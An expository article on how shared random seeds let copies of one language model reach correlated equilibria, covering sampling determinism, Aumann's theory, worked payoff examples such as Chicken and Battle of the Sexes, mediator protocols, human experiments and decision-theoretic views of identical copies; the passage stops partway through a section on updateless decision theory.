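# Shared random seeds and correlated equilibrium among copies of one AI model

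## Seeds, sampling and the games that copies play

Developers often run many copies, or instances, of one language model at once. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, but each has its own context, the text it has received and written so far. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that the agents in one system often run the same model with separate contexts and no shared memory. Such copies may still need to coordinate without communicating, for example by picking the same file format or different halves of a problem.

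A model's choices usually involve some randomness, and by default each copy's random draws are independent of the others'. A developer can correlate them by giving several copies the same random number. Game theorists have studied shared random signals since the 1970s, chiefly through Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on signals from one source. Applying that theory to copies of a model requires knowing where their randomness comes from and which part of it a copy can read.

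### How a seed becomes text

A model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Before the conversion, the software can divide the scores by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to 0.869, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.453.

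The sampling software then draws a token using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. The software lays the token probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, takes the next number in the sequence and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, their stretches end at 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, so a draw of 0.45 picks the third token. The software appends that token to the context, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the generator supplies its next number.

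Sampling is deterministic once the seed is chosen. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampling step as a function that takes a probability distribution and a number and returns a token. The apparent randomness comes from where the seed originates. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) lists typical origins: the time of execution, a value in the source code, or a number that another program supplies.

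Two copies can therefore make identical "random" choices if they have the same weights, the same prompt and generators that start from the same seed. They compute the same probabilities for the first token, and their generators supply the same number, so both pick the same token. Each copy appends it, which leaves the two contexts equal and both generators one step further along, so every later token matches for the same reason. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small older model, twice and gives both copies the same seed. On an ordinary processor with matching software versions, the two should produce the same text even though both are sampling.

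The argument assumes that equal contexts give exactly equal scores, which may not be true on a busy server. A server handles requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order gives slightly different sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tests how much this matters. The lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable token and draws no random number, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software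 was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar remedy for SGLang, another program for serving models.

Providers therefore promise little about repeatability. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists the seed as an optional beta setting and offers only a "best effort" at repeating results. Microsoft warns in its documentation that longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with a seed. An operator who runs the model on their own machines has more control. *Reproducibility*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, gives 0 as the default seed and explains how to make results repeat exactly, though only on the same hardware and software version.

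### The sampler seed and the context seed

The sampler seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The operator or the software sets it, and the model never receives it as input. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling step as "external to the model". A sampler seed can therefore couple the draws of two copies, but neither copy can look up the seed and reason from it. A copy does read the tokens it has already written, and these depend on the seed. If it knew that it shared both its prompt and its sampler seed with another copy, it could infer that the other had written the same words. Without that knowledge, it could not infer anything about another copy from its own words.

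A context seed is a random or arbitrary number that a copy can read in its input or compute from it. A developer can write "the random number for this task is 0.639" into every prompt. Even if nobody planned a seed, copies can compute one from something they all see, such as today's date or the name of the task. For example, copies that follow the rule "option A on even days, option B on odd days" all choose B if they see the date 7 October.

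Current models are much better at using a random number they are given than at inventing one. Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a random number of about 0.639 and asked it to pick evenly among seven colours. The model multiplied the number by seven, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, took the colour in that position, purple. Two copies with this number in their prompts would both choose purple whatever their sampler seeds, provided that each did the arithmetic correctly. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for even choice, while the two smaller models failed.

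The same kinds of model did badly when asked to draw evenly without a number to start from. They favoured particular values, such as 7 and 42, and changing the temperature did not fix this. Asking the models to make up a seed first did not help either, because they favoured particular seeds. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) presents a more elaborate version of that idea, a prompt that has the model write out a complex random string and derive its choice from the string by a stated procedure. The string is a context seed that the copy makes for itself. Because the string comes from the sampler, copies with different sampler seeds will usually write different strings, and copies with the same prompt and the same sampler seed will write the same one.

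Developers can use both kinds of seed if their provider allows it. The sampler seed may not always be available, since a developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* complains that OpenAI's newer interface has no such setting. This is weak evidence, but worth checking before relying on a sampler seed. A context seed needs only a line of text. The copies can use only the context seed, because they have to see a number to follow a plan such as "if the number is even, do this".

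### Private randomness, shared randomness and the index

Private randomness consists of random draws that are independent across copies, so knowing one copy's draw gives no information about another's. Shared randomness consists of draws that several copies have in common. Either kind of seed can supply either kind of randomness, depending on which copies get which number.

| | Private randomness | Shared randomness |
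|---|---|---|
| Sampler seed | a different seed for each copy | one seed for all copies |
| Context seed | a different random number in each prompt | the same random number in every prompt |

In the sampler-seed row, the coupling is exact only if the copies also have the same prompt. The context-seed row doesn't require this, because a copy can read the number whatever else its prompt contains.

Copies may also have an index, a label that differs between copies and that each copy knows of itself, such as "you are worker 2 of 5". An index need not be random. It gives otherwise identical copies a reason to behave differently. Suppose copies 1 and 2 both read the same random whole number. If it is even, copy 1 takes option A and copy 2 takes option B; if it is odd, they swap. Each copy then takes each option half the time, and the two never choose the same one. If they had only the common number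 and applied the same rule to it, they would always choose the same option.

### Nash equilibrium and four situations

Game theory describes such problems by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan for choosing an action, and it may be random, such as "A with probability 0.6, otherwise B". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which any randomization is independent between players and no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

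Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 point if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to B alone drops from 1 point to 0. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. Against a fair coin, A and B both earn half a point on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. No other mixture is an equilibrium. If one player chose A with probability 0.6, the other would average 0.6 points by always choosing A and 0.4 by always choosing B, and so would always choose A.

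The coin-tossing equilibrium is the worst of the three, worth half a point instead of one, and for copies it can be hard to avoid in other games. Two copies with the same prompt and no index compute the same probabilities, so they follow the same strategy whether or not that suits the task. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the standard term "symmetric Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium in which every player has the same strategy. If the payoffs are reversed, so that the players score only when they choose differently, one taking A and the other B is an equilibrium, but it needs two different strategies. The only symmetric equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin, which fails half the time. Sinishaw and colleagues use Nash equilibrium as the reference point for agents without a common signal because its random strategies are independent, a restriction that correlated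 equilibrium removes.

Four situations recur when copies of one model choose separately:

- In a matching task, copies succeed by choosing the same option: two copies writing different parts of a program must give a shared function the same name.
- In a splitting task, copies succeed by choosing different options: two copies looking for faults in a program with two modules should take one module each.
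- Copies can have partly conflicting goals because they act for different people: two assistants must settle on one meeting time, and one client prefers the morning while the other prefers the afternoon.
- Copies can face an opponent: several copies guard a set of servers against an attacker who tries to guess which ones they will leave unwatched.

Independent mixing gives low payoffs when goals partly conflict. In an example from Sinishaw and colleagues, two players get 3 and 2 respectively if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each chooses its own favourite with probability 0.6. Both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and both choose B with the same probability, so more than half of all attempts fail. Each player earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if they always settled on the other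 player's favourite.

Randomness serves a different purpose against an opponent, which is to make a player unpredictable. Gu and colleagues asked models to act as a patrol that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each with equal probability because an attacker was watching. Even the best possible patrol, which chooses at random, loses to the attacker 75% of the time because it leaves three servers uninspected. Three Gemini models inspected so unevenly that an attacker who had learned their tendencies would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

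The baseline for the first two situations is simple. If two copies with private randomness choose evenly between two options, they match half the time and differ half the time. With ten options, they match one time in ten. Models seldom choose evenly, and any lean makes matches more common. If each copy picks A with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an even choice and 0.82 when p is 0.9. At the extreme, Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off answered 42 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, so two such copies match without a shared seed.

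If the two copies receive the same prompt and sampler seed, and the arithmetic is reproducible, they always make the same choice. Each copy still chooses A under half of all seeds and B under the other half. The copies now solve the matching task every time instead of half the time, but they never solve the splitting task. For the same reason, developers who give one job to several parallel workers can end up paying for the same answer several times.

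## Correlated equilibrium, and what a seed that everyone can read achieves

Copies whose goals partly conflict can use a common random number to coordinate, as long as none of them does better by ignoring it. Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) introduced correlated equilibrium, which makes this condition precise. In a correlated equilibrium, the players may act on related observations, such as different information about one random number.

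### States, observations and recommendations

Aumann's setup begins with a random state, such as the roll of a die, whose probabilities all the players know. Each player observes the state only in part. For example, player 1 might learn whether the roll was even, and player 2 whether it was higher than 3. A strategy assigns an action to everything a player might observe. The strategies form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

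A source of such signals is called a correlating device. If the players' observations are independent, the device supplies only private randomness and the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If every player observes the whole state, the device is a public randomization, like a coin tossed in front of everybody. Most of what is new in the theory concerns the cases in between, where the observations are related but not identical.

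Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, simplified the definition. The device draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and privately recommends to each player its own action. The players know how likely each combination is. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to do better by disobeying when the others obey.

Any correlated equilibrium of the 1974 kind can be rewritten so that the device simply recommends an action to each player. Suppose a player's strategy is to choose A after any of three observations. A must be a best choice after each of them, so it is still a best choice for a player who knows only that one of the three occurred. The device can therefore replace all three observations with the message "choose A". Every player still has reason to obey, and the same combinations of actions occur with the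 same probabilities. Conversely, any equilibrium in which players follow recommendations is of the 1974 kind, because a recommendation is itself an observation.

With two players, the condition is a list of inequalities. Let p(j, k) be the probability that the device recommends action j to player 1 and action k to player 2, and let u(j, k) be player 1's payoff when they choose those actions. For every recommendation j and every alternative q,

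Σₖ p(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0.

The bracket is what player 1 gains by obeying instead of switching to q when player 2 has been recommended k. The sum weights that gain by the probability that j and k are recommended together. Dividing the sum by the total probability of j would give player 1's expected gain from obeying, but it would not change the sign. Player 2 has inequalities of the same form. There are four inequalities in all if each player has two actions, and 180 if each has ten.

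These inequalities are linear, meaning they never multiply one unknown probability by another, so linear programming, a standard technique, can find the correlating device with the highest total payoff. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium do multiply the players' separate probabilities, which makes them harder to solve. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a survey marking fifty years since the original article, report that correlated equilibrium "behaves much better" than Nash equilibrium in studies of computational difficulty. Linearity also means that if a developer uses one obeyed device 30% of the time and another 70%, the mixture is a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities, so every average of Nash equilibria does too.

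In the 1987 paper Aumann also proved that players reach a correlated equilibrium whenever they start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) that each maximizes its expected payoff given its information. Without shared starting probabilities, almost any outcome can count as an equilibrium. Aumann constructs a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each expects to win 3 points. A developer who relies on a correlating device should therefore state its probabilities in every copy's prompt, so that the copies do not guess them differently.

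### One game, four ways to randomize

Suppose two copies work for different clients and send requests to the same server. Each can yield, by sending its requests slowly, or push, by sending them as fast as it can. If both yield, both clients get good service. If one pushes while the other yields, the client of the copy that pushes gets slightly better service than if both had yielded, and the other client gets much worse service. If both push, the server fails and neither client gets any service. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and the payoffs below are the ones Aumann used, with copy 1's payoff first.

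| | Copy 2 yields | Copy 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Copy 1 pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both copies yielding is not an equilibrium, because either one could push and get 7 instead of 6. In the two Nash equilibria without randomness, one copy pushes and the other yields. The copy that yields gets 2, but it would get 0 if it pushed as well.

The game also has an equilibrium in which the copies randomize independently. If copy 2 yields with probability q, copy 1 averages 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q by yielding and 7q by pushing. Copy 1 is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires q = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so both copies yield with probability 2/3, and each averages 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both yield 4/9 of the time, and the server fails 1/9 of the time.

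A public coin can choose between the two pure equilibria. On heads, copy 1 pushes and copy 2 yields, and on tails they swap. Neither gains by disobeying, since the copy that should push would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding, and the copy that should yield would drop from 2 to 0 by pushing. Each averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. The coin prevents every server failure but gives each copy a lower average payoff than independent mixing, because the copies never both yield, which would give a total payoff of 12 instead of 9.

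A device that gives each copy a private recommendation can include the outcome where both yield. It draws one of three combinations with equal probability: both yield, only copy 1 pushes, or only copy 2 pushes. If both obey, each copy averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. A copy told to push knows that the other was told to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A copy told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to push or to yield, so it averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by pushing. Neither copy can therefore gain by disobeying while the other obeys. A copy told to yield accepts the risk of getting only 2 because it cannot tell whether the other is yielding too.

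The device can do better by recommending that both yield more often. If each of the two unequal combinations has probability p, both copies yield with probability 1 − 2p. A copy told to yield obeys if 6(1 − 2p) + 2p is at least 7(1 − 2p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/4. Each copy's average payoff is 6(1 − 2p) + 9p = 6 − 3p, so p should be as small as the inequality allows. At p = 1/4 each copy gets 5.25 on average. Recommending that both push would only lower the payoffs. An uneven device could not raise the total either, because averaging it with its mirror image would give a symmetric device with the same total. Forges and Ray give a general formula for the best device in games of this type, and it also gives p = 1/4 for these payoffs.

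| Method | Both yield | One yields, one pushes | Both push | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Independent mixing | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Three equally likely recommendations | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

At p = 1/4, a copy told to yield averages 14/3 whether it yields or pushes, so a slight arithmetic error could lead it to push. At p = 0.26, each copy still averages 5.22, and a copy told to yield does slightly better by obeying. That makes p = 0.26 seem the more sensible choice for a model that reasons imperfectly.

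Forges and Ray also describe one of Aumann's examples from 1974, a game with three actions per player. A device with three equally likely states gives each player a payoff of 5, while the best Nash equilibrium gives 14/3.

### The limit on a seed that everyone can read

Now suppose that every copy can read the whole seed. Each copy has a plan, possibly including private randomness, for every seed value s. In an equilibrium, each copy's choice after s must be a best reply to the others' choices after s. Otherwise, some copy could raise its average payoff after s by changing its plan for s alone, and because s comes up with positive probability, its overall average would rise too. All the copies know s, and any further randomness they use is independent, so their play after s is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

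If every copy can read the whole seed, then in any correlated equilibrium the copies play a Nash equilibrium at each seed value. Their average payoffs are therefore an average of Nash payoffs, weighted by how often each value comes up. The developer can achieve any such average by assigning one equilibrium to each range of seed values. This argument assumes that a copy can change its own plan while the others keep theirs, which is doubtful for copies that choose one policy together.

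In the server game, the Nash payoffs are (7, 2), (2, 7) and (14/3, 14/3). The largest total among them is 28/3, so no average of them can give both copies more than the 14/3 that independent mixing already gives them. If the developer wants equal payoffs for the two clients, a seed that both copies can read is no better than independent mixing, and it cannot give them the 5 or 5.25 that the private devices do.

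Giving each copy an index lets the copies behave differently, but they can still reach only averages of Nash outcomes, because each copy knows the other's index and the rule and so can work out what the other will do. Blume (2025) notes in *Correlation through Language Games* that the same limit applies to players who exchange public messages that everyone understands.

Public messages can, however, replace the seed. In a procedure that Blume describes, both players simultaneously announce 1 or 2 at random, then play one equilibrium if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. As long as one player chooses 1 and 2 with equal probability, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other does, so neither player can bias the result. Two copies that can send each other simultaneous messages could toss a fair coin this way without an operator.

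Whether such a coin is worth having depends on the payoffs, even within Chicken. In Blume's version, each player gets 4 if both yield and 0 if both push, and if only one pushes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. The coin gives each player an average of 3.5, compared with 10/3 from independent mixing. The course notes *Correlated equilibrium* use a more extreme case, in which two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each gets −100 in a crash. Drivers who mix independently average 0, while a traffic light that favours each of them half the time gives them an average of 0.5. Both drivers can see the light, and no private device could improve on it, because their payoffs never total more than 1.

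### Where a readable seed is enough

A common seed is most useful in the game economists call Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. The two assistants arranging a meeting are an example. Suppose a morning meeting is worth 2 to copy 1's client and 1 to copy 2's client, an afternoon meeting is worth 1 and 2 respectively, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both.

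| | Copy 2 proposes morning | Copy 2 proposes afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 proposes morning | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Copy 1 proposes afternoon | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the copies randomize independently, copy 1 must propose the morning with probability 2/3. Copy 2 then averages 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from proposing the morning and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from proposing the afternoon, so it is willing to randomize. By the same reasoning, copy 2 must propose the afternoon with probability 2/3. Each copy averages 2/3, and they propose different times with probability 5/9.

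Now suppose both copies see the same random number and are told to propose the morning if it is even and the afternoon if it is odd. Each client gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, averaging 1.5. Neither copy gains by breaking the rule alone, since its client gets nothing if the two propose different times. Aumann uses this game and half-and-half device to illustrate his definition. In the version from Sinishaw and colleagues, with payoffs of 3 and 2, the same rule raises the average from 1.2 to 2.5.

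The limit to averages of Nash payoffs does not lower the total payoff here. The total can never exceed 3, and the copies reach 3 whenever they agree on a time, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the server game, the total is highest when both copies yield, which is not a Nash equilibrium. A developer can apply the same test to other games. If the outcomes with the highest total payoff are all Nash equilibria, a seed that everyone can read is enough to share them out fairly. Otherwise, hiding part of the seed may help.

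### Giving each copy part of the seed

To get 5 each in the server game, a developer can write a short program that draws 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and puts one word into each copy's prompt.

| Seed | Word in copy 1's prompt | Word in copy 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | push | yield |
| 2 | yield | yield |
| 3 | yield | push |

Both words come from one seed, but copy 1 learns only whether the seed was 1, and copy 2 learns only whether it was 3. To reach 5.25, the program draws from four seeds instead, two of which give "yield" to both copies. The developer can show both copies the whole table, because the inequalities assume that the copies know the probabilities. Only the draw has to stay secret. Ordinary code should make the draw, because models choose numbers unevenly on their own.

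The plan fails if a copy can work out the seed. Suppose copy 1 can and copy 2 doesn't suspect it. When the seed is 2, copy 1 knows copy 2 will yield, so it pushes and gets 7 instead of 6. Its average rises from 5 to (7 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.33, and copy 2's falls to (2 + 2 + 7)/3 = 3.67. If both copies can work out the seed and each believes only it can, both push when the seed is 2, and each averages (7 + 0 + 2)/3 = 3. If each knows the other can too, the seed has become public and the Nash limit applies. The best they can then do with equal payoffs on seed 2 is to mix independently, for an overall average of about 4.56, which is less than they would get by ignoring the seed.

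A developer could make the seed recoverable by accident in several ways:

- The prompt contains the whole number and asks copy 1 to look only at the first digit and copy 2 only at the last. A copy cannot avoid reading what is in its context.
- The seed comes from today's date or the task's name, by a formula that the copies know or can guess.
- The program writes both recommendations to a log or a shared folder that the copies can open.

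The inequalities allow for a copy that uses everything in its context to get its client the highest payoff, so the developer has to withhold any information the copy shouldn't use, rather than ask the copy not to use it.

The copies could also commit to the device before they see any recommendation and let a program carry out the recommended actions. Each copy then decides only whether to accept the package. Forges and Ray give an example with three actions per player in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. Committing to a device that draws three combinations with equal probability gives each player 4, and a player who refuses while the other accepts gets at most 8/3. Economists call the weaker condition, that neither player gains by refusing when the other accepts, coarse correlated equilibrium. It allows no additional outcomes when each player has only two actions,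 as in the server game. People also seem reluctant to accept such a package. Forges and Ray describe an experiment with similar games in which fewer than 10% of pairs accepted, although about 70% of subjects accepted a lottery with the same odds when it was offered to them individually.

### Replacing the trusted program

The scheme so far relies on a trusted mediator, the developer's program, to draw the seed honestly and hide each copy's recommendation from the others. That is reasonable when one developer runs all the copies, but less so when the copies act for different clients who don't trust each other's software. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, show how a much simpler machine can replace the mediator. Each player privately sends the machine a number, and it makes one public announcement by looking the numbers up in a fixed table. It draws no random numbers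 and sends no private messages.

For the device with three equally likely recommendations, each copy sends 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The machine announces a letter from this table, which is Lehrer and Sorin's with the letters changed.

| | Copy 2 sends 1 | Copy 2 sends 2 | Copy 2 sends 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 sends 1 | X | X | Z |
| Copy 1 sends 2 | X | Y | Y |
| Copy 1 sends 3 | Z | Y | Z |

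Copy 1 then looks at the row for the number it sent. It yields if the announced letter appears there twice and pushes if the letter appears once. Copy 2 does the same with its column. Suppose copy 1 sends 1, copy 2 sends 2, and the machine announces X. X appears twice in row 1, so copy 1 yields. It appears once in column 2, so copy 2 pushes. Of the nine cells, three lead both copies to yield, three lead only copy 1 to push, and three lead only copy 2 to push, which reproduces the device worth 5 each.

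The announcement is public, but it means different things to the two copies because each knows only its own number. After sending 1 and hearing X, copy 1 knows that copy 2 sent 1 or 2. Copy 2 yields in one of those cases and pushes in the other, so copy 1 is exactly as uncertain about copy 2's action as if it had received the private recommendation "yield". A copy can't gain by choosing its number strategically as long as the other copy chooses each number with equal probability, because every row and every column then leads to the same probabilities.

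Lehrer and Sorin prove that this kind of machine can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers, for any number of players. The guarantee covers only players who deviate alone, so two players who pool their numbers could defeat it. The machine also has to keep the players' numbers secret and follow its table.

Copies of one model may break a further assumption, that each player chooses its number independently and gives every option equal probability. If copy 2 always sent 1, copy 1 could send 2 every time, hear X, push while copy 2 yields, and get 7. Two copies with the same prompt and the same sampler seed would send the same number, so the machine would always announce a letter from the table's diagonal, where both copies yield. They would get 6 each, but a copy that knew their numbers always matched, and could change its action without the other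 copy doing the same, would push. Each copy should therefore get its number from a separate random number generator.

Players can sometimes do without a machine. With two players, ordinary conversation isn't enough, because both see every message. Blume reviews the alternatives. Imre Bárány showed that four or more players can replace the mediator by talking privately in subgroups, provided that they can sometimes verify what others said earlier. Dino Gerardi showed that five or more can do so without verification. Two players can replace the mediator if they can exchange urns, physical containers whose contents stay hidden, or if their computing power is limited. Cryptography usually relies on limited computing power, which means a player can hold an encrypted message but cannot decode it in any reasonable time. Two copies could in principle use encryption too, but they would need code to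 do it and would have to keep their keys out of any shared log.

Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, describes a protocol for five or more players. Three of them prepare a coded list of recommendations, and the other two select an entry at random and pass on recommendations that only the recipients can decode. Unlike earlier protocols, it can exactly reproduce equilibria with irrational probabilities, such as one involving the square root of 2. A developer has little need for this, since rounding the probabilities slightly works almost as well.

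Blume gets around the limit on public talk in another way, by supposing that the players may not understand each other. In his example, a doctor and a lawyer play his version of Chicken. Each announces a word from their own jargon, and each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3. A player who understands the other's word uses the two words as a coin toss, and a player who doesn't yields. All the messages are public, yet the outcome is the same as with the device that has three equally likely recommendations, so each player's expected payoff is 11/3 instead of the coin's 3.5. Copies with the same weights will usually understand the same words, so the trick does not carry over directly. A developer could imitate it by giving each copy a decoding key with probability 2/3, independently and without telling the other copy.

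### Whether people follow recommendations

Although the theory shows that players have no reason to disobey the recommendations, people may not follow them in practice. Economists have tested whether they do, mostly in games like the two above. Forges and Ray report an experiment with Chicken by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% from devices that were not. With two actions, a subject who ignored the advice and chose at random would match it half the time, so the subjects largely disregarded the devices that were not equilibria.

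Subjects still ignored a quarter of the good recommendations, and they followed some kinds less often than others. Forges and Ray describe another Chicken experiment whose designers chose the payoffs so that subjects would lose equally by disobeying either recommendation. Subjects who received private recommendations followed 75% of those to yield but only 65% of those to push. In games like Battle of the Sexes, subjects were less likely to obey when the two equilibria were more unequal. Disobedience also weakens the case for obeying, because the inequalities assume that everyone else obeys. In the server game with the three-recommendation device, for example, a copy told to yield should push if it expects the other to yield more than two-thirds of the time.

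The wording of a shared signal also affects coordination, although in theory it should not. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, had subjects play Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 9 and 3. Independent mixing gives each player 2.25 on average, and following a public coin gives each 6. Some subjects saw the coin's result as the name of an action, X or Y, and others saw a meaningless symbol, @ or #. Subjects coordinated better with the action names, especially when they met a different partner each round. Those who saw symbols gradually learned to use them, but different groups settled on different meanings. A developer can avoid this problem by writing the recommended action into the prompt.

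Subjects who kept the same partner often ignored the device and took turns, choosing X in one round and Y in the next. Duffy and colleagues point out that taking turns gives the same average payoff of 6 without randomness. But both players have to remember the earlier rounds. Copies with separate contexts can't do this unless the developer gives them a record of past rounds or at least a round number, and a round number that every copy can read is itself a context seed.

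## Whether the no-deviation condition fits copies of one model

In a correlated equilibrium, neither copy would gain by disobeying its recommendation while the other obeys. Two copies that run the same program on the same input with the same seed can never differ in this way, because they always do the same thing. Decision theorists disagree about whether such copies should still apply the no-deviation condition.

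### Why identical copies cannot deviate alone

Consider again the two copies that each choose to yield or push when they send requests to a server. The argument that the no-deviation condition does not apply to them has five premises:

1. Both copies run the same program, meaning the same weights and the same sampling software.
2. Both copies receive the same input, with no index and no private word in either prompt.
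3. Both copies use the same random numbers, because they have the same sampler seed.
4. Equal inputs and equal random numbers always give equal outputs, which requires exactly repeatable arithmetic.
5. A copy should judge an action by everything that would be true if it took that action, including what the other copy would then be doing.

The premises about the software imply that the copies always choose the same action, so copy 1's client can never get the 7 points for pushing while copy 2 yields. The only possible outcomes are 6 points each if both yield and 0 each if both push. Under the premise about judging actions, copy 1 should compare 6 with 0, so it yields. The obedience inequality compares 6 with 7 instead.

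A developer can check the premises about the software, and can make them false by changing one word in one prompt. The last premise is a claim about rational choice, so testing the software cannot settle it. Someone can accept that the copies always match and still think copy 1 should push, because its pushing does not cause copy 2 to push.

Matching also doesn't determine which action the copies will take. In *Dependency Equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) discusses an older version of the argument, the mirror principle, according to which two people in the same decision situation act the same way. This leaves two possible outcomes, and both people prefer the one in which they cooperate. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because two people who both act selfishly also satisfy the principle. The principle therefore doesn't explain why rational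 people would cooperate.

A weaker version of the argument applies to copies with different sampler seeds. They compute the same probabilities but sample their actions separately, so one may push while the other yields. However, neither can change its probability of pushing without the other doing the same.

### Each copy as a separate player

The standard view keeps the inequalities, and the definition that Forges and Ray give makes no exception for players who are alike.

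The consequences are clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two copies work for different clients, and each can share its search results with the other or keep them. Each client starts with 1 point. Sharing takes 1 point from a copy's own client and gives the other client 2. The resulting payoffs are the ones Spohn uses.

| | Copy 2 shares | Copy 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
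| Copy 1 keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Keeping earns a copy's client 1 point more than sharing, whatever the other copy does. Let a be the probability that a correlating device tells both copies to share, and b the probability that it tells only copy 1 to share. In the cases where copy 1 is told to share, obeying contributes 2a to its average payoff and disobeying contributes 3a + b. Obeying is at least as good only if a and b are both zero, so a device that satisfies the no-deviation condition never recommends sharing. The only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, with both copies keeping their results, whatever the seed and however the developer divides it between the prompts.

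The main defence of this result is causal. Copy 1's choice has no effect on copy 2's session, so copy 2's choice is a fixed fact that copy 1 doesn't know. Whatever copy 2 chooses, copy 1's client does better if copy 1 keeps its results. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, connect this reasoning with causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal consequences and treats the choice as independent of everything else. They point out that the theory recommends defection even in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two identical copies of an AI agent play against each other.

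Keeping the inequalities is also useful in practice, because a client who can edit the prompt of its own copy can make that copy deviate alone, even if the copy would not have deviated by itself. If both copies of the server program always yield, a client who adds the line "always push" gets 7 instead of 6, and the other client drops to 2. A plan that satisfies the inequalities gives clients no reason to make such an edit.

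### One rule for every copy

The policy-level view evaluates a rule that all the copies follow, instead of one copy's action. Its main source is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of two versions. In the original version, an agent receives an input and calculates the expected payoff of each possible output for that input. In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent compares complete rules before it looks at any input. A rule f assigns an output to every input the agent might receive, and its expected payoff is

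EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum runs over E, the possible ways the programs that make up the situation could run. U(E) is the value of that outcome, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent followed rule f. The agent finds the rule with the highest EU and then applies it to whatever input it receives. Dai revised the original method after finding a case where copies with different inputs had to choose different outputs, which that method did not guarantee.

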